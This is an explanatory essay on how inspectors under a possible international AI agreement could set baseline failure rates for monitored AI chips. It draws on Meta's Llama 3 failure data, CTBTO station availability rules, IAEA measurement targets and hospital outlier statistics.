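# Why AI chip failure rates differ between operators and states, and how an inspector should allow for it

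## What a chip failure rate measures and why an inspector would need one

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, with fast memory stacked next to the processor. Data centers install them in servers, or nodes, which usually hold eight AI chips each, along with ordinary processors, a power supply and network cards. The largest training runs link thousands of nodes. Few companies can make AI chips, and frontier AI development needs large numbers of them, so several proposals for international limits on AI begin with counting chips and tracking their locations.

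*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, which needs no new technology but does require states to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, the chips could report remotely by attestation, in which each chip periodically sends a cryptographically signed message showing which chip it is and what state it is in. The chip signs with a private key, a secret number inside that one chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The exchange can also help to locate the chip, because the time it takes to answer servers at known places limits how far it can be from them. However, someone who extracted the private key could send messages in the chip's name from somewhere else.

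A stolen key can make a chip appear present when it is not, but a more common problem is an attestation gap, in which a chip that should send attestations sends none. There are at least four possible explanations. The chip may have broken. It may be sound but without power, because the grid failed or the operator shut the hall down for maintenance. It may be running normally but disconnected by a failed network switch or a cut cable. Or someone may have taken it away to use it unmonitored. The inspector receives nothing in any of these cases. A chip can attest that it works but not that it has failed, so the explanation has to come from the operator, who is the party under inspection.

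Diversion is a plausible explanation. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips were diverted in the course of trade rather than from a monitored hall, but a treaty would not end the demand for them. Some gaps will be honest, because chips break. To tell whether a state's gaps are suspicious, an inspector needs a failure baseline, which is the number of failures to expect from an honest operator in a given period.

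### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no international regime of this kind exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that international proposals are at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, starting with security features inside the chips, and warns that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

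The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would require a way to track where advanced chips are, through facility inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee text, which allows up to a year after enactment before the requirement on exported chips begins. Lawmakers were negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the defense bill was still pending.

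Even if it passes, the act would enforce one country's export controls, not put several states under a common inspector. The practical problem is similar, though. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study of location checks for export control, recommends using remote signals as the main method and physical inspections to follow up leads. An unexplained attestation gap would be one such lead, and someone would have to decide how many gaps are worth a visit.

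### Interruptions, temporary faults and permanent failures

Much of the published evidence comes from companies that train large models, and these companies mostly log interruptions to jobs. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one failed chip can halt thousands of working ones. A job can also be interrupted without any fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 interruptions that engineers made on purpose, mostly to change the code.

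A temporary fault is one that a reset, a reboot or a software fix clears, after which the same chip returns to service. A permanent failure takes the chip out of service until someone repairs or replaces it. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware as it stands from those that call for a reset, repair or replacement, so it groups chips that need only a reset with chips that need repair or replacement. In the studies it cites, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% of failures on 256 GPUs. Resets and reboots would have cleared some of the remaining failures, so both figures are best read as minimums for the share of temporary faults.

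Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 nodes, where operators recorded 17 failure events in 55 days. An inspector who counted each event as a dead chip would wrongly conclude that the cluster loses 22% of its chips a year. Ten of the 17 events came with an error code from the GPU's driver software, and for all ten the first listed remedy can return the same chip to service. Those remedies are restarting the session after two memory errors, resetting the GPU after five link errors and one timeout, and rebooting the node after two chips had dropped off the server's internal connection. Some of them may have failed, and Lablup does mention hardware replacements.

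Absence from a job is also a poor sign of chip failure. Lablup's operators often kept particular nodes out of the main training run because they suspected them of being slow, and three nodes accounted for over half of all such exclusions. Many of the excluded nodes were running smaller jobs, so their chips could have kept attesting. In another case, some nodes stayed out for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed the software licenses.

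### Rates and units

The annual failure rate is the number of failures in a year divided by the number of chips in service. Few studies last exactly a year, so the usual route is to divide the failures by the chip-time over which they occurred and scale up:

annual failure rate = failures ÷ (chips × days) × 365

Multiplying failures per chip-hour by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the annual failure rate per chip. Some operators instead report failures per thousand node-days, where one node-day is one server in service for one day. With eight chips to a node, a thousand node-days are 8,000 chip-days, so one failure per thousand node-days is 365 ÷ 8,000, or about 4.6% per chip per year. An annual rate of 1% per chip equals about 0.22 failures per thousand node-days, or 1.14 per million chip-hours.

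Mean time to failure is the reciprocal: the average chip-time that passes per failure. A 5% annual rate gives 20 years. This doesn't mean that chips last 20 years. It means that 20 chips, at their present rate, would produce about one failure a year between them, and a rate from a short study carries no information about how the chips will wear out later. (The annual rate is also a count, not a probability, since one chip can fail twice. At a few percent the difference is negligible.)

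A job's mean time to failure is a different quantity from a chip's, and much shorter, because any one of the job's chips can stop it. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 of Meta's GPUs and 2.7 hours for the company's Llama 3 run on about 16,000. At that rate, the 1,024-GPU job would stop about 1,100 times a year. If every stop were a dead chip, it would lose more chips in a year than it uses.

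### The Llama 3 figures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained that family of models, contains all the figures required for the formula. The hardware and practices it describes are now dated, but it still works well as an example. Over 54 days, on up to 16,384 H100 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. The exposure is 16,384 × 54 = 884,736 chip-days, so the annualized rate for faulty GPUs is 148 ÷ 884,736 × 365 = 0.061.

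| Cause of interruption | Count | Per million chip-hours | Per thousand node-days | Per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.1% |
| GPU memory | 72 | 3.4 | 0.65 | 3.0% |
| All unexpected causes | 419 | 19.7 | 3.8 | 17.3% |

The figure of 16,384 chips is a maximum, so the true rates were a little higher if fewer chips were running on some days. Meta's table lists 30.1% beside the 148 faulty GPUs, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The counts add up correctly, unlike the percentages, so they are the safer basis for calculating rates.

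The 6% and 3% are rates of interruption, and they may well overstate how many chips died. Meta does not say how many chips it replaced. It does report that the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, but an inspector can't infer the number of dead chips from that, because automation can move the job from a dead chip to another server.

Servers that fail repeatedly also inflate the count. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs in which engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) records a similar pattern for GPUs that detach from their server. One node had two such incidents within about a month and another had three in ten months, so a count of incidents would show five failures from two nodes.

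A job's log can also undercount failures, because it misses chips that fail while idle or in reserve and chips that operators remove before they interrupt the job. More importantly for an inspector, a server fault can stop eight working chips from attesting at once. The Llama 3 table attributes 21 interruptions to parts of the host server such as power supplies, network cards and processors. If each of these had cut off a whole node, 168 chips would have stopped attesting, more than the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs. Not every such fault would do that (a failed disk need not stop a chip from attesting), but a baseline for failed chips is still different from a baseline for attestation gaps. The number of chips not attesting on a given day also depends on how long repairs take.

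Failure rates also change over time. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, against 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. They attribute 7.4% of interruptions to faulty GPU computation and 22.9% to GPU memory. Assuming eight chips per server, that is about 0.8% and 2.4% per chip per year. The memory rate has improved slightly, while the rate for faulty GPUs has fallen to roughly an eighth of its former level. Salpekar and colleagues credit the latter drop to work on specific faults and aggressive isolation of malfunctioning chips. Part of it may come from a change in labels, because some GPU errors are now counted as faults in devices on the server's internal connections, a category that was negligible before and now accounts for 18% of interruptions. Either way, an inspector who had written 6% into a treaty in 2024 would be using a number that the same company's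 later data don't support.

### Two ways for a baseline to go wrong

Suppose a state runs 10,000 monitored chips and the inspector expects 6% of them, or 600, to fail each year. If the true rate is 2%, only 200 fail, and the state could take 400 working chips out of monitoring and report them as failed without exceeding the expected total. If the state's chips are old and poorly cooled and the true rate is 9%, 900 fail, and the inspector might falsely accuse the state of removing the extra 300. Raising the expected rate makes false accusations less likely but concealed removal easier, and lowering it does the reverse. An inspector who has only a count of chips that have stopped reporting can't eliminate both errors by choosing a different rate.

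There are three main views on how an inspector should allow for chip failures. One is a uniform baseline, which allows every state and operator the same failure rate. Another is an adjusted baseline, which varies with stated conditions such as chip age, cooling or power supply. The third is to count a chip reported as broken as working until an inspector has physically checked it.

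## The case for one failure rate for every state

No published proposal for verifying AI agreements appears to set a numerical allowance for broken chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the task as locating the chips once and then making sure they stay monitored, without specifying how many may drop out because of genuine failures. Ansari finds a similar gap in a related method, monitoring power consumption. Nobody has published an estimate of how often an inspector using it would mistake other computing for AI training, and Ansari wants those error rates established before regulators rely on it. Nobody seems to have argued in print for applying one baseline failure rate to every state's AI chips either, so the case for doing so has to come from general reasoning and older treaties.

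A single failure rate appeals to governments because it treats them equally. A state is more likely to sign an agreement if its rivals accept the same obligation, and an inspector who allowed one state 4% and its neighbor 9% would be publicly judging the quality of their engineers and power grids. The states would also agree on the rate before any chips went missing, when none of them knew which figure would favor it in a later dispute. After that, an operator with more failures than the rate allowed could not excuse them by blaming a hot summer or a bad shipment of chips.

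A uniform baseline also gives a state little to manipulate. The inspector needs only the number of chips in service and the number that failed. Adjusting the baseline would also require chip ages, hall temperatures and power records, much of which would come from the operator under inspection. A state could still keep thousands of obsolete, mostly idle chips on its books and use the failures allowed for them to hide the removal of newer chips. Counting each chip model separately would mostly prevent this.

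Finally, a fixed allowance for failed chips gives states a reason to maintain their equipment. If the allowance rose with the temperature of the data hall, a state could get a larger one by leaving its cooling broken. Under a fixed allowance, the extra failures caused by neglect would lead to an inspection.

### Where to set the limit

If every state is held to one failure rate, someone has to choose that rate. Suppose that honest operators lose between 2% and 9% of their chips a year, with an average of 6%. With a limit of 2%, the best operator's rate, a cheat could pass off very few diverted chips as failures, but nearly every honest operator would exceed the limit. With a limit of 9%, the worst operator's rate, hardly any honest operators would be accused, but the states that run their chips best could hide the most diverted chips, and those may well be the states with the most advanced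 AI programs.

Setting the limit at the average failure rate has problems of its own. Even an operator whose true rate is exactly average will exceed the limit in about half of all years, by chance. If 600 of an operator's 10,000 chips are expected to fail in a year, and they fail independently, the standard deviation is about √600, or 24, so an honest operator needs a margin of roughly 50 failures to stay within the limit in most years. The limit would also rise for every state if several of them over-reported failures.

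A defender of a single rate would probably do best to choose the rate that a competent operator with ordinary equipment can achieve, plus a margin for chance. This is likely to be somewhat below the average, because the average includes badly run sites. Weak operators would have an attainable target, and the limit wouldn't loosen if they got worse. A fairly tight limit is tolerable if a state that exceeds it gets a visit, but if the state faces a sanction, the defender would have to set the limit much closer to the worst operator's rate.

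### The test ban treaty's monitoring stations

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its organization, the CTBTO, had 301 monitoring stations installed by the end of June 2025, or 94% of the planned total (CTBTO, 2025). Some record seismic waves or infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), and others sample the air for radioactive material. Host states usually choose the people who run them. As Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) explain in *CTBTO*, each station also uses a form of attestation, signing its data with a private key held in tamper-resistant hardware.

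According to the CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), primary seismic, infrasound and underwater sound stations must deliver at least 98% of their data over a year, which allows about seven days of loss. Stations that collect radioactive particles must deliver at least 95%, with no more than seven days of downtime in a row and 15 in a year. These requirements vary with the technology but not with the host state.

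The drafters knew that conditions would differ and that availability depends heavily on power failures, lightning and communications. They responded mainly with engineering: solar power where possible, protection against lightning, and equipment that needs little cooling. They also made a few exceptions. Existing auxiliary seismic stations, which back up the primary ones, could enter the network with 90% availability. Limits on downtime could change at extreme sites such as the Arctic, and particle stations with transport less than once a week were to be given spare parts. This precedent is therefore not perfectly uniform, but the exceptions are narrow and the drafters wrote them down in advance.

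The 98% figure limits lost time, whereas a failure baseline limits the number of faults. If 6% of chips failed each year and nothing else interrupted their attestations, the fleet would fall below 98% only if repairs took more than four months on average. A uniform limit on lost time would therefore be easy to meet for operators who can get replacements quickly and hard for those who can't.

The stations also store at least seven days of data and send it late if the connection fails, which shrinks the gaps left by innocent faults such as a cut cable. AI chips could store signed messages in the same way, provided that the inspector could trust their timestamps.

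Sid Ahmed reports in *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* that about 73% of primary seismic stations meet the 98% requirement, a share that has been roughly stable since 2013. Marty (2019), in *The IMS Infrasound Network*, reported that about two-thirds of infrasound stations met it in the years after 2013, and Sid Ahmed puts that share above 90% by 2022. Both sets of figures somewhat overstate compliance because they include data without a verified signature, which the formal definition excludes.

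These statistics show that the host country matters, but not how availability varies from one host country to the next, because they sort stations by technology and by cause of failure. Sid Ahmed found that the largest source of lost data at primary seismic stations was a category called "Host Country", made up of non-technical problems that often take long discussions to resolve. There were few such incidents, but a lot of data was lost in each. Equipment faults were far more common. They caused little data loss at primary and infrasound stations but a great deal at auxiliary stations, partly because money was short.

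*Successes in improving Data Availability for RN station with long term issues* (Hamani, Johannsen and colleagues) describes stations with chronic outages in five countries. The station in Kiribati ran entirely on diesel generators, all of which failed after poor maintenance, and the bad power damaged most of the equipment. Poor power also caused repeated failures in Kuwait and Tanzania. In Mexico, maintenance staff found that the electrical grounding was wired incorrectly. The station in Portugal was inside an airport and had a long outage when its operators had trouble getting in.

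Power is also the most important technical cause of downtime in the wider record, and Marty attributes half of all downtime at infrasound stations to it. Spare parts come up often too. In *Key factors that improved Data Availability at IMS RN stations*, Hamani, Johannsen and colleagues describe a program that keeps critical parts at every radionuclide station and the more expensive detectors in depots around the world, because shipping and procurement take a long time. Customs clearance may be part of that delay, but they do not single it out.

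Two of Marty's observations support a uniform baseline. First, the initiative, responsiveness and technical skill of station operators are by far the main drivers of high availability, so a demanding rule at least puts pressure on people who can improve it. Second, it is often hard to tell whether equipment failed by itself or because of the environment or misuse. Sid Ahmed, who draws on about 1,000 problem reports a year, has the same difficulty when a failure has several causes. These engineers are studying their own network and have no reason to deceive one another. An inspector judging a rival state's excuses would find it much harder to determine why equipment failed.

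### Common targets for errors in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors face a problem much like the one with silent chips. A state declares how much uranium or plutonium a facility holds, inspectors measure some of it, and the results never match exactly. Someone has to decide how large a mismatch measurement error alone could produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published common expectations for this error since 1993, most recently in *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022).

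Each target value is the uncertainty that a typical facility laboratory should achieve under normal conditions. A defender of a uniform baseline would want a similar standard for chips. To set the values, IAEA analysts start with more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. They estimate the random error, which varies from one measurement to the next, and the systematic error, which shifts a whole set of measurements in the same direction. Experts from laboratories, facilities and national authorities then review the estimates and agree on the final values. An AI inspectorate could build a failure baseline in much the same way from chips that operators reported dead and inspectors then examined, but it would first have to collect the records.

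As a precedent for one rate everywhere, the target values are weaker than they first appear. The same table applies to every state, but it has many rows. For measurements of volume in the tanks used for accounting, the target is 0.12% at new, large facilities and 0.36% at older ones whose designers did not have precise measurement in mind. Crane-mounted scales may have twice the usual uncertainty outdoors. The uncertainty from taking a sample is 0.05% for uranium pellets and 10% for dirty scrap. Translated to chips, this would be a table of failure rates by age or cooling that ignored the name of the state, which is closer to an adjusted baseline. (Nuclear accounting also has limits specific to individual facilities, which are a better precedent still for adjustment.)

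The target values aren't a regulatory requirement either; the IAEA describes them as a goal. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications* treats them as a benchmark at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, and accepts larger uncertainties in some cases.

The IAEA's target values do show why a common number should be revised. The agency has updated them about once a decade, and its experts have proposed moving to continuous review. An older set of standards from the 1970s, which gives the total error to expect for each type of facility, has never been revised and still reflects what operators could achieve then. Chip failure rates can change much faster, so a uniform baseline would need a fixed update schedule, agreed in advance so that no state could reopen the number during a dispute.

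### Unequal effects and the offer of help

The main objection to a uniform baseline is that some honest operators would find it much harder to meet than others. An operator with new chips, a steady grid and the maker's own repair service could easily stay under a 6% limit. Another operator, equally honest, might have old chips, frequent power cuts and no official source of parts. In the IAEA's terms, the second operator's excess failures are a systematic error. Unlike random error, this doesn't average out, so more data only makes the operator look more guilty. Giving operators an incentive to maintain their equipment doesn't solve the problem when the national grid or another country's export controls cause the failures.

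Defenders of a single rate can reply that a state with poor power should get help with equipment instead of a higher allowance. A higher allowance covers chips that someone took as well as chips that broke. Better power equipment prevents some of the real failures without loosening the limit.

The station record supports this reply. In Kiribati, the CTBTO and the local operator installed two new generators, power conditioning, backup power and air conditioning, and staff trained the operators on site. Hamani and colleagues report that this restored availability. They also report success in Portugal, where the solution included an escort car for the operators. *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Senegal funded by the European Union,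 Italy and Germany. Sid Ahmed credits the rise in infrasound availability partly to major upgrades, though newly built stations also raised the share.

However, most of this evidence comes from the organization that provided the help, and the Hamani posters describe selected successes without giving availability before and after. The primary seismic stations are a harder test. The share that meets 98% has barely moved after years of maintenance and engineering projects, and a new generator can't fix the largest cause of loss there. Stations also keep needing help. Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco surveyed station operators and national data centers in *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy* and found that about 60% of stations might need work on their infrastructure, mainly power or housing.

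The record may not carry over to chips for two further reasons. First, a station that misses its target becomes a candidate for an upgrade, so its operators have good reason to report faults frankly. CTBTO (2024) lists low availability and a lack of spare parts among the triggers. An operator that reported too many dead chips, by contrast, would come under suspicion. Second, a generator sent to Kiribati doesn't help anyone test a bomb, whereas a replacement AI chip is the very thing the agreement limits. States would be reluctant to supply one to a rival unless they received the dead chip in exchange.

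The CTBTO has used both help and a looser rule. According to Marty, the 98% requirement will apply strictly only once the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, the organization set a target of 90% for 2014 to 2017 and requires 96% before it can commission the network. A defender of a single failure rate could do something similar for chips and still treat states equally, by starting every state at the same generous limit and tightening it on a published schedule while the help arrives. This would leave more room for concealed removal in the early years, in well-equipped states as much as in poor ones.

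## The case for rates adjusted to each operator's conditions

A fair test compares an operator with honest operators working in similar conditions. Suppose that two operators each have 1,000 chips and each report 60 failures in a year. An honest operator would expect 30 failures in the first one's conditions and 60 in the second's. The inspector wants to know whether either has secretly removed 30 working chips. For the first operator, a count of 60 is more than 100,000 times more likely if it removed 30 chips than if it removed none. For the second, it is several thousand times less likely. The same count is therefore strong evidence of concealed removal in one case and strong evidence against a removal of that size in the other. (These ratios assume that chips fail independently and that the inspector knows both honest rates exactly. In practice the evidence would be a good deal weaker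 in both directions.)

Because these two operators have identical counts, an inspector using a uniform baseline has to treat them alike, clearing both if the limit is 6% and accusing both if it is 3%. An adjusted baseline can reduce both false accusations and concealed removals, because it uses information that a bare count leaves out. It is also stricter for operators with new chips and steady power, who would otherwise have the most room to hide removals. Supporters of adjustment can still favor sending help to operators with poor equipment. But until the help works, those operators' extra failures are genuine, and an inspector who ignores the cause will misread them.

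Statisticians in medicine and engineering have long used the methods that an adjusted baseline for chips would need.

### Grouping, regression and partial pooling

The simplest method is to group chips by model and age, find each group's failure rate across all operators, and apply those rates to each operator's mix of chips. Suppose that chips of a certain model fail at 5% a year in their first year, 3% in their second and third years, and 7% after that. A state with 2,000, 5,000 and 3,000 chips in those age groups would have a baseline of 100 + 150 + 210 = 460 failures a year, while a state with 10,000 chips in their second or third year would have a baseline of 300. The inspector can then divide each state's reported failures by its baseline. Hospital statisticians do the same with deaths. *The probability of being identified as an outlier* defines the standardised mortality ratio as observed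 deaths divided by the number expected from a reference population.

HQIP's *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), guidance for comparing hospitals and other healthcare providers in England, describes grouping as easy to carry out and understand. But it also notes that cutting a continuous quantity such as age into bands loses information, and that the groups soon become too small. Five chip models, four age bands, three levels of cooling and three of power quality would make 180 groups. A state with 10,000 chips would have an average of 56 in each group, and at a 4% failure rate only about two of those would fail in a year.

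For these reasons HQIP recommends a statistical model instead. For chips this would probably be a Poisson regression, which estimates how the failure rate changes with each measured condition:

log(expected failures) = log(chip-years) + β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × temperature + β₃ × power cuts

A chip-year is one chip in service for one year. The analyst fits the values of β to the records of many operators, and each condition then multiplies the failure rate by some factor. Suppose the rate is 3% for a two-year-old chip in a cool hall, and is multiplied by 1.1 for each further year of age and by 1.2 for each additional 5°C. Five-year-old chips in a hall 5°C warmer then have an expected rate of 3% × 1.1³ × 1.2, or 4.8%.

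It is difficult to decide which conditions to adjust for. HQIP's rule for hospitals is to adjust for characteristics that exist before treatment starts, such as the patient's age and the severity of the disease, because the comparison is meant to test what the hospital does afterwards. A similar rule for chips would allow adjustment for the chip model, the climate and the national grid, but not for clogged filters or a cooling system that the operator never repaired. Conditions are not always easy to separate from the operator's performance. Hot halls may tend to have less skilled staff, in which case the regression would attribute some of the staff's mistakes to heat, and the operator would not be held responsible for them. HQIP similarly warns that adjusting for deprivation or ethnicity may hide established inequalities. The operator also supplies many of the measurements and could falsify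 them.

Operators with the same chips, temperature and power will still have different failure rates, for reasons nobody has measured. Partial pooling deals with this by blending an operator's own record with that of its peers. The longer the operator's record, the more weight it gets.

The usual version describes the spread of true failure rates among honest peers with a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a mean of a/b and a standard deviation of √a/b. For a failure rate λ, its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). If failures are independent, the probability that an operator has x failures in T chip-years is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+x−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is the blended estimate:

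estimated annual failure rate = (a + failures) ÷ (b + chip-years)

The peers' data therefore act like an extra record of *a* failures in *b* chip-years. Engineers use the same approach for machinery, and the *Handbook of Bayesian reliability estimation methods* illustrates it and related methods with failures of nuclear reactor components.

### Why a large fleet's own record dominates

Suppose honest peers' failure rates average 4% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This gives a = 4 and b = 100. Two operators report the same raw failure rate of 9%.

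| Operator | Failures | Chip-years | Own rate | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 200 | 9% | 67% | 7.3% |
| Large | 900 | 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 8.95% |

The small operator's estimate is (4 + 18) ÷ (100 + 200), or 7.3%. Its 18 failures might be partly bad luck, so the formula moves the estimate toward the peers' 4%. The large operator's estimate is (4 + 900) ÷ (100 + 10,000), or 8.95%, and the peers' rate has little effect on it.

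If the operator reports honestly, this is correct, because 900 failures in 10,000 chip-years are far too many to be bad luck if the true rate is 4%. However, the operator may also report chips it removed as failures, and the formula can't separate them from chips that broke. Suppose 400 chips broke and the state took another 500 and reported them as failed. If the inspector uses the blended estimate as next year's baseline, the state will be allowed 895 failures. If 400 chips break again, it can take nearly 500 more within that allowance. The states with the largest fleets, which an agreement would most need to constrain, would in effect set their own baselines.

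Collecting more data from the peers would not fix this, because b depends on how much the peers differ, not on how many chips they have. Even if their standard deviation were only half a percentage point, the large operator's estimate would still be 8.3%. An inspector could cap the weight of the operator's own record, or count only failures that someone has physically confirmed. The inspector could also leave the operator's own record out of its baseline and check whether its count would be unusual for an honest peer.

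### How English hospitals are compared

Health statisticians use this last approach. A hospital may have a high death rate because it treats sicker patients, had bad luck, or provides poor care. HQIP's guidance requires adjusting for the mix of patients and then sets limits around the expected result. A result more than two standard deviations from the expected one is an "alert", and one more than three away is an "alarm". If every provider were performing as expected, 95% would be within the first limit and 99.8% within the second.

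Analysts often show these limits on a funnel plot, which sets each hospital's result against its expected number of cases. The limits narrow as hospitals get larger, because chance has less effect on a large total. Analysts can base the expected result on the average of the other hospitals, so that no hospital influences the standard it has to meet. HQIP notes that this matters most when there are few providers. It would matter a lot for an AI agreement, since only a few states are likely to have very large fleets.

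In the example above, the peers' 4% average gives the large operator a baseline of 400 failures. If chance were the only source of variation, the standard deviation would be √400, or 20, and the operator's 900 failures would be 25 standard deviations above the baseline. But an honest operator with a true rate of 6%, only one standard deviation above average in the spread of its peers' rates, would report about 600 failures and also be far beyond the alarm limit. English hospitals have had the same problem: in one set of data on emergency readmissions, most hospitals were outside even the three-standard-deviation limits.

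*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* sets out the usual remedy, which is to add the variance between honest institutions to the variance due to chance. For the large operator, a spread of 2 percentage points is 200 failures, so the standard deviation becomes √(20² + 200²), or about 201. Its 900 failures are then 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, which is enough for an alert but not an alarm.

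The drawback is that the limits no longer narrow much for large operators. *Stafford Hospital*, an article in *Significance* about how statisticians judge hospital death rates, makes this point about the limits that the National Health Service uses. In the chip example, the alarm would sound at just over 1,000 failures, so a state with a true failure rate of 4% could remove about 600 of its 10,000 chips without setting it off. If measured conditions explained most of the differences between peers and cut the remaining spread to half a percentage point, the alarm would sound at about 560 failures, and the same state could remove only about 160. Probably the best practical argument for collecting data on age, temperature and power is that it lets the inspector tighten the limit without wrongly accusing more operators.

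HQIP also gives providers a chance to respond before they are confirmed as outliers. The audit team has 10 working days to check its data and analysis, then five to notify the lead clinician, who has 25 to identify errors or justify the result. The team then has 20 to review the answer. For an alarm, it also informs the health regulator, which recognizes that chance alone can cause an alert and does not usually take action against a provider that responds properly. An AI inspectorate could copy most of this, but 60 working days would give a state about 12 weeks to use diverted chips, longer than the 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta analyzed.

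A state that is diverting chips also wants to report failures that did not happen, while a hospital has no reason to invent deaths. Hospital methods can show that a count is unusual for the conditions, but they were designed for institutions that want a low count.

### Facility-specific limits in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors deal with operators who may have something to hide, and they too adjust their limits. At plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, they call the mismatch between the books and the measurements material unaccounted for:

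material unaccounted for = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, analysts calculate a standard deviation for this difference at that plant from the operator's measurement uncertainties and the quantities of material. They typically treat the difference as statistically significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero.

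The IAEA expects a different level of uncertainty for each type of facility: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. An inspector who applied 1% everywhere would miss large losses at enrichment plants and raise constant false alarms at waste stores.

The IAEA goes further when it plans inspections and evaluates the results. It calculates "performance values", which are estimates of measurement error for a given facility, category of material and measurement method. These are close to a separate baseline for each operator, but the IAEA derives them, like its target values, largely from paired measurements by operators and inspectors rather than relying on the operator's word. Inspectors can also watch the operator calibrate its instruments, give it reference materials to measure,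 and take samples for analysis. Without such checks, the operator's record is a poor basis for its baseline, as the example of the large operator showed.

Even with good checks, a percentage limit can leave a dangerous amount of material unaccounted for. If a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between two inventories, an uncertainty of 1% is 10 kg, and the IAEA's planning figure for the amount that might be enough for a bomb is 8 kg. Chips pose the same problem, because a few percent of a large fleet is still a lot of chips.

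The analogy is also limited because chips are separate objects that an inspector can count. For nuclear facilities that hold only countable items, the glossary says the difference should be zero, and anything else indicates a problem that inspectors should investigate. An inspector can still count a broken chip, whereas a few grams of powder might seem to vanish from the inventory. Facility-specific limits are therefore a good precedent for adjusting an allowance to local conditions, but a poor one for accepting, without seeing the chip, that a missing chip is broken.

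### The dispute over the IAEA's state-level approach

Governments have already argued about whether an inspectorate may treat states differently. Until the early 2010s, IAEA inspectors mostly followed the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist that set the same activities for a given type of facility in every country. The agency then began to move toward plans written for each state, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a study by VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna. The agency had introduced the first such plan in 2001, but the disagreement became serious only in June 2012, when members of its Board of Governors began to question the idea.

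The agency considers six factors when it writes a plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's previous conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material
- whether inspectors can use certain methods there, such as remote monitoring
- how far the state cooperates
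- the agency's past experience in the state

Some governments thought the third factor might inherently discriminate against developing countries, which are the least likely to have advanced accounting systems. One state feared it would lose its clean overall conclusion if the agency judged its system too weak. Others objected that cooperation is hard to quantify and that political bias or foreign intelligence could influence the results. Russia accused the agency's staff of making decisions "behind closed doors".

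After six technical meetings with member states, the IAEA replied in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It said that equal treatment means applying the same procedure to every state, even if the resulting plans differ. All states with the same type of agreement have the same general objectives. The list of factors is complete, rests on facts, and excludes political considerations. A plan can change how often and how intensively inspectors use existing measures, but it can't create new obligations. On the third factor, the agency said it looks at concrete matters, such as whether the state carries out its own inspections and whether its data meet international target values, and uses the results to find savings such as joint inspections.

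VCDNP largely agrees with the agency. It points out that a capable national system reduces the burden on a state, that a weak one can get technical help, and that cooperation can be measured, for example by how promptly reports and visas arrive. But it concedes that a weak system would require more work from inspectors, and that in theory the agency might be unable to reach its full conclusion about that state in a particular year.

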